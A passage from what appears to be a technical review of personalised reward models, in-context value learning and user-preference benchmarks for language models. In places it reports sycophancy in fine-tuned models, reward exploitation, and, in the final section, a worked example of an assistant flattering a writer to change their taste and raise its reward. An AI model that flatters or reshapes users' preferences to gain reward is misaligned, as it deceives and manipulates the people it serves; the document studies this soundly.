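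A developer could relabel past answers in the same way, using one user's weights on helpfulness and brevity. But the operator in these tests stated the trade-off directly as a number, β, and the labels reflected it, so V0 didn't have to infer it from choices.

### Combining a prediction with a few attempts

GRPO needs many responses to each prompt for a reliable group average. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *V0.5*, reduce the number by combining V0's prediction V with the average reward v̄ of k fresh responses. Each response earns 1 if correct and −1 if not. The combined estimate is

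estimate = ω · v̄ + (1 − ω) · V, where ω = D / (D + 1/k) and D = max(0, (v̄ − V)² − 1/k).

The term 1/k is the most that chance alone would add to the squared gap on average. If the squared gap is smaller than 1/k, the system relies entirely on V0. Suppose V0 predicts 0.2, which corresponds to a 60% success rate, and three of four responses are correct, giving an average of 0.5. The squared gap is 0.09, below 0.25, so the estimate stays at 0.2. If all four are wrong, the squared gap is 1.44, ω is 0.83 and the estimate falls to −0.79.

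A large gap also triggers more responses. The system starts with four and stops once

k ≥ 16 − 1/D.

In the case with four wrong answers, D is 1.19 and the target is just over 15 responses. The system recalculates the target as more responses come in. When D is 0, it stops at four responses.

Zhang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics this way. The model learned faster than it did with GRPO or its variant DAPO, and they report final accuracy more than 10% higher. Even without the extra responses, fixed groups of four or eight outperformed GRPO with groups of sixteen. Training failed with groups of one or two. With a single response, one wrong answer makes the system treat a prediction of 0.2 as unreliable, even though that prediction implies a wrong answer 40% of the time.

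A similar rule could keep a shared reward model's estimate until a user's few, noisy choices clearly contradicted it. The rule would need a different noise term, because comparisons don't measure reward directly.

### Other attempts at the same question

V0 makes one prediction, before the answer begins. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (Manvi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) predicts a value after every token. Its context contains other complete attempts at the same problem by the same policy, each with its reward.

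Manvi and colleagues generated 32 attempts at each of many mathematics problems with Qwen3-1.7B, marking every attempt right or wrong. They then trained a copy of the model to predict the final reward from each point in an attempt, given the others. In its general form, the training minimises

Σ (V(text so far, other attempts) − final reward)²,

with the sum running over all tokens and attempts. For right-or-wrong rewards, they use the equivalent loss for probabilities.

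The value function can use the other attempts to infer what earns a reward and how this policy tends to continue from a given point. Their average reward is also a good first estimate before the answer begins. Supplying only the correct answer helped less; it establishes what earns a reward but gives no information about the policy.

The context must leave out the attempt being evaluated. When the researchers included it with its reward, the model copied the reward. Its training loss fell to zero, but it predicted the same value at every token, so the predictions could not show where the answer had gone wrong.

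To check the predictions, they picked nine points in each of 16 attempts, had the policy finish the answer eight times from each point and averaged the rewards. In the middle third of an answer, the squared error was 0.12 with the other attempts in the context and 0.29 without them. In the first third, it was 0.08 with them and 0.17 without. Each doubling of the number of attempts cut the prediction loss by about 10%.

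These values make it possible to credit individual tokens:

credit for a token = V(after the token) − V(before it).

In the earlier Fibonacci example, writing 10 instead of 8 might lower the value from 0.9 to 0.1. The wrong number then gets −0.8, and the correct numbers before it get close to zero. GRPO would penalise every token in the failed answer equally.

Manvi and colleagues used the values to train the 1.7-billion-parameter model on 1,024 new attempts. The table gives its accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, depending on whether the training relied mainly on final rewards or entirely on predicted values:

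| Value function | Mainly final rewards | Only predicted values |
|---|---|---|
| Without other attempts | 17.3% | 11.5% |
| With other attempts | 16.6% | 29.3% |

The model scored 9.5% before this training and 19.0% with GRPO. The gain appears only when training depends on the value function, which is good evidence that the better predictions caused it. The result covers one small model, and the value function stayed fixed throughout, so it didn't have to track a changing policy.

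In mathematics, the rewards are the same for everyone. If one user had rated the other attempts instead, the context would reflect that user's taste, and the method could in principle predict how much they would like the finished answer. But the user would have to rate up to 31 answers to one question, and could then just choose the best of those.

### Policies that take choices as context

A policy can use a user's choices directly, without a value function. In *Personalized Adaptation via In-Context Preference Learning*, Lau, Choi and colleagues (2024) train one policy, the Preference Pretrained Transformer, for many kinds of user. At each turn it offers two responses and the user picks one. The responses and the user's choice then go into the context for the next turn.

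The training uses direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the policy from comparisons without a separate reward model. Lau and colleagues add the user's history H:

loss = −log σ(β · log[π(chosen | x, H) / π₀(chosen | x)] − β · log[π(rejected | x, H) / π₀(rejected | x)]).

The loss falls when the policy makes the chosen response more likely, and the rejected one less likely, than the original policy π₀ does. Since the earlier choices in H come from the same kind of user as the new comparison, the policy learns to use them to predict later choices.

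Lau and colleagues ran a tiny experiment and did not test a language model. Each question was three random numbers, with four possible responses. Three simulated groups each ranked the responses in their own fixed order, so the policy mainly had to infer which order applied. The policy, a six-layer transformer, earned more reward as its history grew over 15 turns. It consistently beat a version of Personalized Soups that chose among 100 mixtures of three separately trained models. It also did better for a user whose reward was a random weighted mixture of the three groups' rewards, although training had included only users from the three groups.

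Dong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*, extend the idea to tasks with many steps, in a framework called in-context preference-based reinforcement learning. The context contains comparisons from a new task, either between two actions at each step or between two complete runs. For single steps, they start from a utility function A that takes the comparisons D as input and train it to satisfy

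P(action a preferred to a′) = σ(A(s, a | D) − A(s, a′ | D)).

They then rewrite this loss in terms of the policy, much as direct preference optimisation does, so they don't need to train A separately. For complete runs, they train a model that assigns a reward to each step, so that the preferred run has the higher total. They then use a standard method to train a policy on those rewards.

In one task, an agent searched a 10 × 10 grid for a hidden goal, with 80 goal positions used for training and 20 others for testing. In the other, a robot arm reached for a point in space, with 45 training targets and 5 test targets. The models were small transformers with 4 to 8 layers, and the context held at most three recorded runs.

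With step-by-step comparisons on the grid, the agents matched a model trained on true rewards and optimal actions only when the context came from good runs. On the robot task, the policy trained from comparisons alone beat that model. The grid is the better test of learning from comparisons, because the paper lists the target position among the agent's observations in the robot task. If the agent could see the target, it didn't need comparisons to find it.

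Comparisons of complete runs carried less information and gave weaker results, but on the robot task the method still did better than an ordinary algorithm that learned each test task from scratch over 1,000 episodes.

The utility function A comes closest to a value function that adapts to choices. Dong and colleagues simulated step-by-step choices based on how well each action would turn out if the best policy were followed afterwards. A function that fits these choices therefore recovers each action's long-term value, up to a constant for each situation.

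Real people may not judge steps this way. Suppose the user who wants only brevity has to choose between openings L and R. If the user imagines the best ending for each, L leads to 9 and R to 3, and the Bradley–Terry model gives a 99.8% chance of choosing L. If the user instead goes by what the assistant usually writes, L leads to 0, and the chance drops to 5%. The likely choice reverses even though the user's taste is the same, so a model that makes the wrong assumption about how the user looks ahead will learn the wrong value.

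### A task, an ability or a person

All these methods adapt from context, but the contexts describe different things:

| Method | Context | What the context describes | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative Value Learning | Videos labelled with progress | A task | Progress |
| V0 and V0.5 | Prompts marked as successes or failures | A policy's ability | Chance of success |
| In-Context Value Learning | Scored attempts at one problem | A task and a policy's ability | Expected final reward |
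| In-context preference-based reinforcement learning | Simulated choices between steps or runs | A task | Actions |
| Preference Pretrained Transformer | Simulated choices between responses | A person's trade-offs | Responses |

These methods differ in what would change if one user were replaced by another with opposite tastes. V0's record of correct answers and the marked attempts in In-Context Value Learning would stay the same. The grid agent's comparisons would change only if the hidden goal moved. The Preference Pretrained Transformer's history would change, but that model is a policy and does not predict future reward.

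No published work appears to condition a value function on a real user's choices, though several methods come close. As Barreto and colleagues note, variational preference learning conditions both the policy and the reward model on a user embedding. The method in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reduces the embedding's influence when the user's preferences are unclear. In both methods, the reward model scores finished responses. The token-level reward models described earlier score unfinished text, but they take stated weights as input, not a user's choices.

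Outside language models, *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization* (2026) fits a utility function to one wearer's comparisons and ratings of assistance settings. The function scores how well a setting suits the wearer in the current conditions, but doesn't predict what will follow. In decision analysis, a "value function" means a person's utility over several criteria, as in *Identifying two piecewise linear additive value functions from anonymous preference information* (2026), so papers that fit value functions to people's choices may not involve future reward.

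A developer could build a personal value function from existing parts by combining a user's fitted weights with successor features for unfinished answers. The developer would have to update the features whenever the policy changed or store several policies.

Manvi and colleagues tested their value estimates by completing each answer eight times from each of nine points. A real user would have to rate 72 completions per answer for the same check. A personal reward model could rate them instead, but the test would show only that the value function agrees with the reward model, not that either matches the user's preferences.

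## How well adapted models predict real people

Most of the accuracy figures so far come from simulated users, whose choices follow a rule that researchers wrote. Tests with real people are less common, and their results are weaker. People choose for reasons that nobody has written down, and they sometimes reverse their choices a few days later.

### Where the test users come from

The simplest simulated users, such as those in UF-P-2, choose between responses using GPT-4's ratings from the UltraFeedback dataset, which score qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. No person made any of the choices, so success with these users would show only that a method can tell a few known types of user apart and predict GPT-4's ratings.

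The simulated users in *PersonalLLM* (2024) are more varied, since each has their own weighting of ten public reward models. The design assumes that reward models rate the same responses as bad but differ in which good response they rate highest. Success with new users of this kind would show that a method can recover an unfamiliar mixture of tastes, but not that real people's tastes are such mixtures, because the simulated users were built that way.

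The choices in PRISM come from real people. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how PRISM's 1,500 participants completed a survey about themselves and what they wanted from AI, then wrote their own prompts, some of them on values or controversial subjects. They rated responses from up to four models on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Success on PRISM would show that a method can predict what people like in answers to their own questions. However, the answers came from models available in 2023 that were instructed to stay under 50 words, so PRISM provides little evidence about who prefers long answers.

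Chatbot Arena's visitors also write their own prompts, but few vote often enough to reveal a personal taste. Ryan and colleagues started with 33,000 conversations from 13,383 users and kept only 131 users for their benchmark, PersonalRewardBench, which also includes 723 PRISM participants. Each user had to supply at least five comparisons. GPT-4o-mini then picked questions that seemed suitable for personalisation, and these went through the filter for disagreement between judges described earlier. The median user has 7 comparisons in the Arena part and 22 in the PRISM part.

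Methods designed for personalisation did poorly on this benchmark. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, GPO, VPL and PAL predicted 55 to 57% of choices on the Arena part and 54 to 58% on the PRISM part, well below the accuracy of the shared reward model of the same size. Adding PRISM participants' demographic details to a prompted judge raised its accuracy by about a percentage point with one of the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models and lowered it by about as much with the other.

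Reddit TLDR has many more comparisons per person, so it suits experiments on how much data a method needs. But its annotators judge summaries of other people's posts, so success there would show that a method can learn an annotator's standards for a good summary, which may differ from what that person wants from an assistant. Meta Reward Modeling beat the unpersonalised model by only about a point on both TLDR and PRISM.

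### Responses that satisfy or violate a rubric

In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built 2,830 pairs of responses in which the right choice depends on what the person asking needs. The questions come from LaMP-QA, a dataset that links each question to the asker's earlier posts and to a rubric of about five points that a good answer for that person should cover.

Gemini 3 Flash wrote both responses in each pair. It had to satisfy the rubric in the chosen response and avoid the rubric's points in the rejected one. In one pair about a problem at work, the rubric includes communication with a supervisor. The chosen response encourages the asker to start that conversation, while the rejected one offers only technical advice.

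Five annotators divided up the responses and scored each from 1 to 5, and the researchers regenerated those that drew complaints. On the rubric, average scores in the three subject areas were 4.84 to 4.93 for chosen responses and 1.44 to 1.49 for rejected ones. The rejected responses were also somewhat worse in general, averaging 4.30 to 4.72 for factuality, relevance and helpfulness, compared with 4.89 to 4.99 for the chosen ones.

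The table shows how often several reward models picked the chosen response:

| Reward model | Arts and entertainment | Lifestyle | Society and culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2, 7 billion parameters | 66.0% | 71.7% | 75.0% |
| InternLM2, 20 billion parameters | 63.2% | 67.3% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 70.9% | 66.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.3% | 70.7% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
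| Gemini 3 Flash, given the profile and rubric | 97.8% | 99.1% | 98.6% |

The best result without the rubric, 75.94%, is the accuracy of a model that received only the question and the two responses. None of the models in the first five rows received the user's profile, so this figure does not show how well a personalised reward model performs.

Such a model can beat chance because some personal criteria are also common sense. For example, most people with a problem at work would benefit from advice about talking to their supervisor. The gap in general quality probably helps too, and differences in style may also help. A simple classifier trained on other pairs from the benchmark could tell chosen from rejected responses 61 to 65% of the time, using only how often each response contained common words such as "the" and "of". But style can't explain everything, because the accuracy of six reward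 models changed by at most 2.1 points when another model paraphrased every response.

In the last row, Gemini was given the criteria and almost always recognised which response met them, which suggests that the pairs themselves are clear. The difficulty is working out the criteria from what is known about the person asking.

### Turning a profile into criteria

The profile consists of the ten past posts most relevant to the new question. When Ma and colleagues added it to the reward models' input, accuracy fell. They attribute the drop to training, since ordinary reward models learn from questions and responses without a user's history.

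To fix this, they trained a planner, a language model that reads the question and the profile and lists likely criteria, on about 24,000 other LaMP-QA questions with known rubrics. The reward model then judges the responses using the planner's list instead of the raw posts. This recovered the lost accuracy and often made the reward model more accurate than it was without a profile, though still much less accurate than with the true rubric.

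Fine-tuned reward models had mixed results when given a description of the user. The researchers trained five types on Chatbot Arena data, with and without the description. It raised accuracy in 12 of 15 comparisons with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model but in only 5 of 15 with a 3-billion-parameter one.

The benchmark has one question per user and no record of the user's past choices, so it tests whether a model can infer someone's needs from old posts rather than infer weights from comparisons. PAL normally fits weights to each user's comparisons, but here the researchers replaced those weights with a network that predicts them from posts. PAL's scores of 49 to 51% without a profile are therefore weak evidence about the original method. The scoring also relies on the assumption that the askers would prefer the response that fits the rubric, since they never judged the responses.

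### Does higher accuracy lead to better answers?

Ma and colleagues also tested six reward models by using each to pick the best of 16 responses from a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and then to train that model by reinforcement learning. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen judge scored the resulting answers against the askers' rubrics.

The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy on the benchmark and the quality of these answers was 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. With six models, a random ordering would give a correlation at least as high about a third of the time for best-of-n and about a quarter of the time for reinforcement learning. Both correlations are higher than those for PersonalRewardBench (0.03 to 0.14), but they don't justify the paper's description of benchmark accuracy as a "faithful predictor" of how a reward model will steer a policy.

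Of the six models, InternLM2 with 7 billion parameters had the highest accuracy on the benchmark and produced the best answers with both methods. But the 1.8-billion-parameter version, which had the lowest accuracy at 54% on average, came second both times. The reinforcement learning was also erratic, perhaps because it had no penalty for moving away from the original policy. One reward model produced a policy that scored 0.36 on lifestyle questions and 0.02 on society questions, compared with 0.15 and 0.14 for the untrained model.

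Rezk and colleagues found a similarly weak link between the accuracy of a reward model and that of the policy whose output it guided during generation. Kendall's tau, a measure of how often two rankings put a pair in the same order, was between 0.08 and 0.31. Reward models whose accuracy differed by 20 points produced almost equally good policies.

One plausible reason is that the two responses in a benchmark pair differ more than a policy's own responses do. A reward model may identify a response that ignores the user's needs and still fail to find the best of 16 that all partly meet them. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) reports evidence of this kind from nine datasets. When the researchers selected responses by their similarity to a text known to suit the user, the best match kept improving as they generated more candidates. That is partly inevitable, since a larger pool can't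 lower the highest score, but it shows that the pool contained well-matched responses, which a leading reward model failed to find.

Cai and colleagues warn that the usual risk of a policy exploiting errors in the reward can increase when the reward is based on one user's limited feedback.

### People judging answers adapted to them

The more direct test is to ask people whether they prefer answers adapted to them. The 28 volunteers in the study by Shenfeld and colleagues, described earlier, preferred the adapted answers 67% of the time. Singh and colleagues got a similar result with FSPO, using a much smaller model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters.

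FSPO trains a policy to read a few comparisons from a user and then answer a new question for that user. In each training step, the policy sees some of one user's comparisons and adjusts its probabilities to favour the response that the same user chose in another. Let h be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response, minus the same amount for the rejected one. The loss is

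loss = (h − 1/(2β))².

Direct preference optimisation keeps pushing the two responses apart, but this loss stops doing so once h reaches the target 1/(2β). In an extended version, the policy first writes a description of the user, then answers with that description in its context.

All the training users were synthetic. Singh and colleagues created 1,500 personas and had a language model choose on their behalf. To vary the responses, they asked for several viewpoints on each question and then for an answer from each viewpoint. A persona with no stated diet might favour vegan recipes in one comparison and a steakhouse in the next, so whenever a description left a choice open, they added a detail that settled it. This reduced the average uncertainty of the choices from 0.64 nats, close to the 0.69 of a coin flip, to 0.13 nats.

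With synthetic users, FSPO's answers beat those of the original Llama model 82.6% of the time, and 90.3% with the written description. The original model won 90.9% of the time when given the true persona. However, a model trained with the same loss but no personalisation won 72.4% of the time, so a large part of FSPO's advantage came from better answers in general.

In the human study, 50 people labelled some pairs and then judged answers to 11 questions. They preferred FSPO's answers to the original model's 68% of the time, and to those of a model fine-tuned on varied viewpoints 72% of the time. The study didn't include the unpersonalised model that had a 72.4% win rate in simulation, so it's unclear how much of the preference was due to personalisation.

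PRISM-X includes that comparison. Kirk and colleagues invited PRISM participants back two years later, and 530 people from 52 countries held conversations with four models without knowing which was which. All but some of the prompted models had 8 billion parameters:

- The original model was Llama 3.1 Instruct.
- The prompted model was a Llama model of 8 or 70 billion parameters, with the participant's demographics, and in some cases a GPT-4o summary of their preferences, in its prompt.
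- The pooled model had further training on all PRISM participants' preferences together.
- The personalised model had the same preference data, plus a learned embedding for each participant.

The embedding is ten artificial tokens placed before the prompt. Each participant's tokens are a weighted combination of shared components, much like the personal rewards in a reward-feature model, but the tokens steer the policy directly. The training data included the participants' own ratings, so the study doesn't test adaptation to new users.

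| Model | Share choosing its first response | Rating after the conversation, compared with the original model (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.0% | 0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Personalised | 31.8% | +5.8 |

Pooled training accounts for three-quarters of the gain in ratings. Learning about the individual added 1.5 points but did not significantly change which model people ranked first after the full conversation. The personalised model's advantage might also come partly from the embeddings improving training in general. A human counterpart to the reversal test, in which participants use a model adapted to someone else, would have checked this, but the four models did not include one.

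Response length explains part of the ranking. Each extra 100 characters in a first response multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57, and the prompted model wrote the shortest responses. After adjustment for length, the personalised model still beat the original, but the prompted model's disadvantage in the choices and rankings mostly disappeared. Kirk and colleagues add that they did not optimise their prompts and that prompting probably works better with leading models.

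The two fine-tuned models were also more sycophantic, agreeing with and flattering people more. Among conversations of the same length, participants gave higher ratings to the more sycophantic ones. This is a practical problem for the fifth premise, since a model can match people's choices more closely by flattering them.

The study also had GPT-4o simulate each participant from their survey answers. When GPT-4o read a participant's conversations and ranked the four models, its overall results closely matched the human ones, but it picked that participant's favourite only 40.1% of the time, against 25% for guessing. When it held its own conversations, this fell to 32.3%, and it ranked the first-listed model best 44.9% of the time and the last-listed model best 7.2% of the time. Simulated users may therefore be adequate for comparing models across a population but of little use for predicting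 any one person's preferences.

Choosing among different models might produce larger gains than adapting one small model. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) uses about 115,000 Chatbot Arena votes to estimate how much users value accuracy, length, formatting and other features, and how widely their tastes differ. It then calculates how often a response selected from ten models would beat the one from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model in the sample. Selecting by the prompt alone would win 54% of the time, and selecting by both the prompt and the user's tastes would win 65%.

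These win rates are predictions from the fitted model. No user judged the selected responses, and the 65% is for a system that already knows each user's tastes. Learning those tastes from 40 simulated comparisons would give 58% of the benefit of already knowing them. The system must also generate all ten responses before selecting one. If it used 40 comparisons to assign each user one model in advance, the predicted win rate would fall to 53%.

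### Assistants that remember their users

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a test with more capable models and with people's own information. The 87 participants extracted profiles and recent queries from their ChatGPT accounts and added recent events from their lives. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 then answered their queries twice, once with nine relevant memories and once with none. Participants chose between the two answers:

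| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with memories | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they would clearly improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memories where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

The result also depended on the model. With the middle instruction, participants preferred answers with memories from Claude (48.1% to 36.5%) and GPT (44.1% to 34.9%), but answers without memories from Gemini (59.5% to 30.7%). The study included only pairs in which memories changed the answer substantially, so these figures don't describe everyday use, where memories may often make little difference.

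Automatic judges chose answers with memories more often than the memories' owners did. On pairs with a strong preference, participants chose the answer with memories 45.0% of the time, compared with 67.2% for GPT-5.2 and 81.1% for a public reward model. GPT-5.2's choices matched the participants' in only 58% of these pairs, while always choosing the answer without memories would have matched 55%.

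The researchers did better with a weighted sum of 12 features, such as length, number of headings and whether the answer made unwarranted assumptions about the user. It predicted 72.8% of strong preferences among people whose choices were not used to fit it. The weights were the same for everyone, so the model did not learn any individual's trade-offs.

In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) also found little benefit from personal information. They gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, facts about real users that human annotators had marked as relevant to a prompt. Annotators rated 54.6% of the personalised answers no better than generic ones.

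These annotators were not the users, though, and judging on someone else's behalf is hard. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) reports a small test in which human judges agreed with each other 94% of the time on ordinary prompts but only 40% of the time on prompts that reflected a particular user's needs. The memory study is better evidence because its participants judged answers to their own queries.

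### How often people repeat their own choices

People sometimes change their minds, which limits how accurately any model can predict their choices. In the memory study, ten participants judged 75 of their pairs again after three days and preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. They did so 73.9% of the time when they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better".

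The repeat rate is not itself the limit on a model's accuracy. Suppose a person picks their usual favourite in a pair with probability m each time. Then

repeat rate = m² + (1 − m)².

If a person picks their usual favourite from each pair with probability m = 0.8, their repeat rate is 0.64 + 0.04 = 68%, but a model that always names the favourite is right 80% of the time. If the person is instead certain about 36% of pairs and chooses at random on the rest, the repeat rate is also 68%, but no model can be right more than 68% of the time on average. A repeat rate of 68% therefore puts the ceiling on a model's accuracy somewhere between 68 and 80%, if people's tastes are stable and their repeated choices are independent.

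For strong preferences, the same calculation puts the maximum achievable accuracy between 74 and 85%. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* correctly describes its 72.8% accuracy as close to participants' own consistency, but a better model might still gain up to 12 points. These estimates are rough because the overall repeat rate, based on 75 comparisons, has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, and switching to "about the same" counted as inconsistent.

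Kirk and colleagues measured consistency within a single session by comparing each participant's ratings of the four models with their ranking of the same models. The top-rated model was also ranked first 68.8% of the time. Participants' ratings and rankings agreed on the order of about 78% of all pairs of models, while GPT-4o's rankings agreed with the participants' rankings on about 61%.

In the earlier PRISM results, most personalised methods predicted between 58 and 65% of new users' choices. If PRISM participants are about as consistent as the people in these two studies, methods could improve somewhat but could not reach 90%. There is probably less room for improvement on PersonalRewardBench, because its filters favour close choices. The simulated users built from UltraFeedback always make the same choice from the same pair, so a method could predict them with 100% accuracy, and 75%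 is much further from the maximum than it would be for real people.

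## Preferences that depend on context, conflict or change

Calling preferences "nuanced" is informative only if it identifies something that a fixed list of weights gets wrong. There are four such cases: a person's weights may vary with the situation, the person may be unable to rank the options, asking about a preference may create it, or the assistant may change what the person wants. Non-linear utilities are a separate problem because a better formula for combining the scores can handle them.

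### Brevity at work and detail on health

Suppose a user's weights on helpfulness and brevity are (0.3, 0.7) for questions about work and (0.8, 0.2) for questions about health. Of the two responses from earlier, which score (8, 2) and (5, 6), this user would choose the briefer one for work and the more helpful one for health. A system that fits one set of weights to an even mix of such choices might settle near the average, (0.55, 0.45), which favours the briefer response for both topics. More comparisons of the same kind would only make the system more confident in weights that are wrong for health.

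Learned reward features can partly handle preferences that depend on context, because the features depend on the prompt as well as the response. One feature could measure brevity in answers about work and another could measure it in answers about health, each with its own weight. But the model will learn such features only if its training raters differed in where they wanted brevity.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Orchestrator*, compute new weights for every prompt. A small language model reads the prompt and outputs the weights. To train it, they take responses that people preferred in an existing dataset, score each one on every objective and turn the scores into target weights:

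w_k = exp(r_k / τ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ / τ), with τ = 0.1.

The formula sets the target weights from the preferred response alone, on the reasoning that this response shows which qualities matter for its prompt. However, the weights can contradict the choices behind them. Suppose the preferred response scores 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.6 on brevity, which gives helpfulness a weight of 0.88 and brevity a weight of 0.12. If the rejected response scored 0.9 and 0.2, people gave up some helpfulness to get more brevity, yet under the target weights the rejected response would win by 0.82 to 0.78.

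The method still worked well in tests with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and GPT-4o as the judge. On the benchmark AlpacaEval 2, the model trained with prompt-specific weights beat a reference model 47.3% of the time, compared with 41.4% for equal weights. On Arena-Hard, the figures were 63.5% and 44.2%, but ordinary training on a single reward reached 55.3%, so part of that gap exists because equal weights did poorly. Liu and colleagues also present a theorem meant to show that prompt-specific weights do better than fixed ones. The theorem doesn't establish this because it gives only a lower limit on each method's error. If one error is at least 5 and the other is at least 1, either could be larger.

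The system is trained on many people's choices, so it gives the same weights to any two users who ask the same question. It can learn that people usually want detail in answers to health questions, but not whether a particular user does. A developer could start with these weights and adjust them using the user's own comparisons.

*Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) makes the weights depend on both the person and the situation. A vision-language model describes the robot's camera images, including the type of room, the lighting and any people. A language model turns the user's conversational instructions into written rules for particular settings. Another language model combines these rules with the scene description and outputs weights for four objectives: a short route, distance from objects, distance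 from people, and speed. A policy trained in advance then follows the weights.

In a study, 24 participants rated the better of two language models 6.35 out of 7 for how interpretable its rules were, but they didn't see a robot act on those rules. The researchers tested a real robot separately, with five runs per condition. An instruction to keep away from people raised the robot's average distance from them from 1.01 to 1.25 metres in an office and from 1.42 to 2.01 metres in a kitchen. An instruction to take a short route cut the path in the kitchen from 3.26 to 2.96 metres, but the robot also slowed from 0.24 to 0.09 metres per second. Describing a scene and computing new weights takes about 13 seconds, during which the robot keeps using the old weights. If the vision-language model fails to detect a person, the new weights will be wrong.

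Written rules require far less input from the user than comparisons do. If learning one set of weights takes 30 comparisons, learning separate weights for five contexts would take 150, unless the system can reuse some of what it learned in one context in another.

### Options that a person cannot rank

A person can prefer neither of two options and still not regard them as equal. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) give the example of someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk poverty and a secure one without political freedom. If the options were equal, a slightly higher salary in one country would settle the choice, but a person who can't compare them would remain undecided. They cite experiments that found such gaps in people's preferences.

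Forcing people to choose hides the fact that they can't compare some options. They pick one, perhaps at random, and a Bradley–Terry model treats an even split as evidence of equal rewards. Drago and colleagues therefore let people answer that the first option is better, the second is better, the two are equally good, or the two are incomparable. Practical systems usually discard pairs that people can't decide on, although these pairs show where the objectives conflict.

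Their model gives each answer a score, then makes its probability proportional to the exponential of that score. If δ lists the differences between the two options on d objectives, the scores are:

- first better: (δ₁ + … + δ_d) / 2
- second better: −(δ₁ + … + δ_d) / 2
- equally good: α
- incomparable: γ · √d · std(δ) + β

The standard deviation, std(δ), is large when one option is much better on some objectives and much worse on others. α and β set how likely the person is in general to give each of the last two answers, and γ sets how sensitive they are to such conflict. Suppose α = 0.5, β = 0 and γ = 0.5. If the first option is 3 points better on one objective and 4 points worse on the other, the person calls the pair incomparable 75% of the time. If it is 3 points better on one and 4 points better on the other, the person prefers it 91% of the time.

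Allowing the fourth answer makes fitting harder. Drago and colleagues prove that, with two or more objectives, no model that treats incomparability sensibly has a convex loss, so the fit can get stuck in a poor local optimum. Even with unlimited data, the answers don't fully determine the objectives. If there are two, the data identify them except for which is which and how strongly they conflict. If there are three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives predict the same answers, and only the total of the scores is certain. The paper illustrates these results in a small grid world and doesn't test the model on people.

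In *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026), each teacher judges by a single trade-off, so no one has to compare across conflicting goals. For a simulated running robot, for example, one teacher prefers speed and another prefers low energy use. The system trains a separate reward model for each teacher, then trains six policies that balance the teachers' rewards in different ways. The user picks one of the six.

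On four simulated control tasks, LEMUR came closer to the results of training on the true rewards than did methods that merged the teachers' feedback into one reward. The teachers were scripted, and each answered 3,900 queries by default, although 260 were enough for adequate policies on one task. In the only test with human feedback, members of the research team acted as the teachers and answered 200 queries each.

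LEMUR doesn't offer "incomparable" as an answer. The user faces the conflict again when choosing among the six policies, but can then see what each trade-off means in practice. This fits the advice of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues that a good assistant helps the person make an informed choice between incomparable options rather than pretending to know which is better. For example, an assistant that can't tell whether a writer would want a blunt or a gentle review could offer both.

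### Preferences that the question creates

Psychologists who study constructed preferences have found that people often work out a preference when asked for it. In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' summary of this research, the wording of the options or a number the person happened to see first can change the result. They describe a choice as a process in which the person evaluates the options by several standards, weighs those standards against one another where possible, and then decides.

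If users weigh the objectives anew for each pair of answers, the fitted weights may partly reflect which pairs they saw. Two answers that differ mainly in length draw attention to length, so a user may care more about brevity when comparing them than when reading either one alone. The weights would then predict further comparisons well but serve the user badly in ordinary use. Methods such as PReF, which select informative pairs instead of typical ones, could make this worse.

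One reply, suggested by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, is to model people as making sensible use of limited time and attention, and to treat decisions made after longer thought as better evidence of what they value. In the response-time methods described earlier, a slow choice instead indicates a weak preference. Both can be true of the same choice, since a person may think for a long time and reach a reliable conclusion that one answer is slightly better. But a system that records only the time can't distinguish careful thought from near-indifference.

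### An assistant that changes its user's taste

Reinforcement learning normally assumes one fixed reward function. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) replaces it with a family of reward functions R_θ, where θ stands for the person's current preferences. The AI system's actions can change θ, so the same action can earn different rewards before and after the change.

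Suppose a writer asks an assistant for a review every week and rates each one. The writer initially prefers candour, but a single week of flattery is enough to change that:

| Weekly rating | Candid review | Flattering review |
|---|---|---|
| By the writer's original taste | 6 | 3 |
| By the taste that flattery creates | 2 | 9 |

Over ten weeks, a candid assistant earns 60 points. A flattering one earns 3 in the first week and 9 in each of the next nine, for a total of 84. Those ten flattering reviews are worth only 30 points under the writer's original taste, and ten candid ones would have been worth only 20 under the new taste, so the ratings can't determine which taste should count.

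The system's choice depends on how far ahead it plans. Best-of-n sampling with a reward fitted to the writer's original taste would choose the candid review every week. A value function that predicted the writer's ratings over all ten weeks would favour flattery from the start. The paper shows that existing alignment techniques can create incentives of this kind. Its argument is formal, so it doesn't establish how often real assistants influence people in this way.

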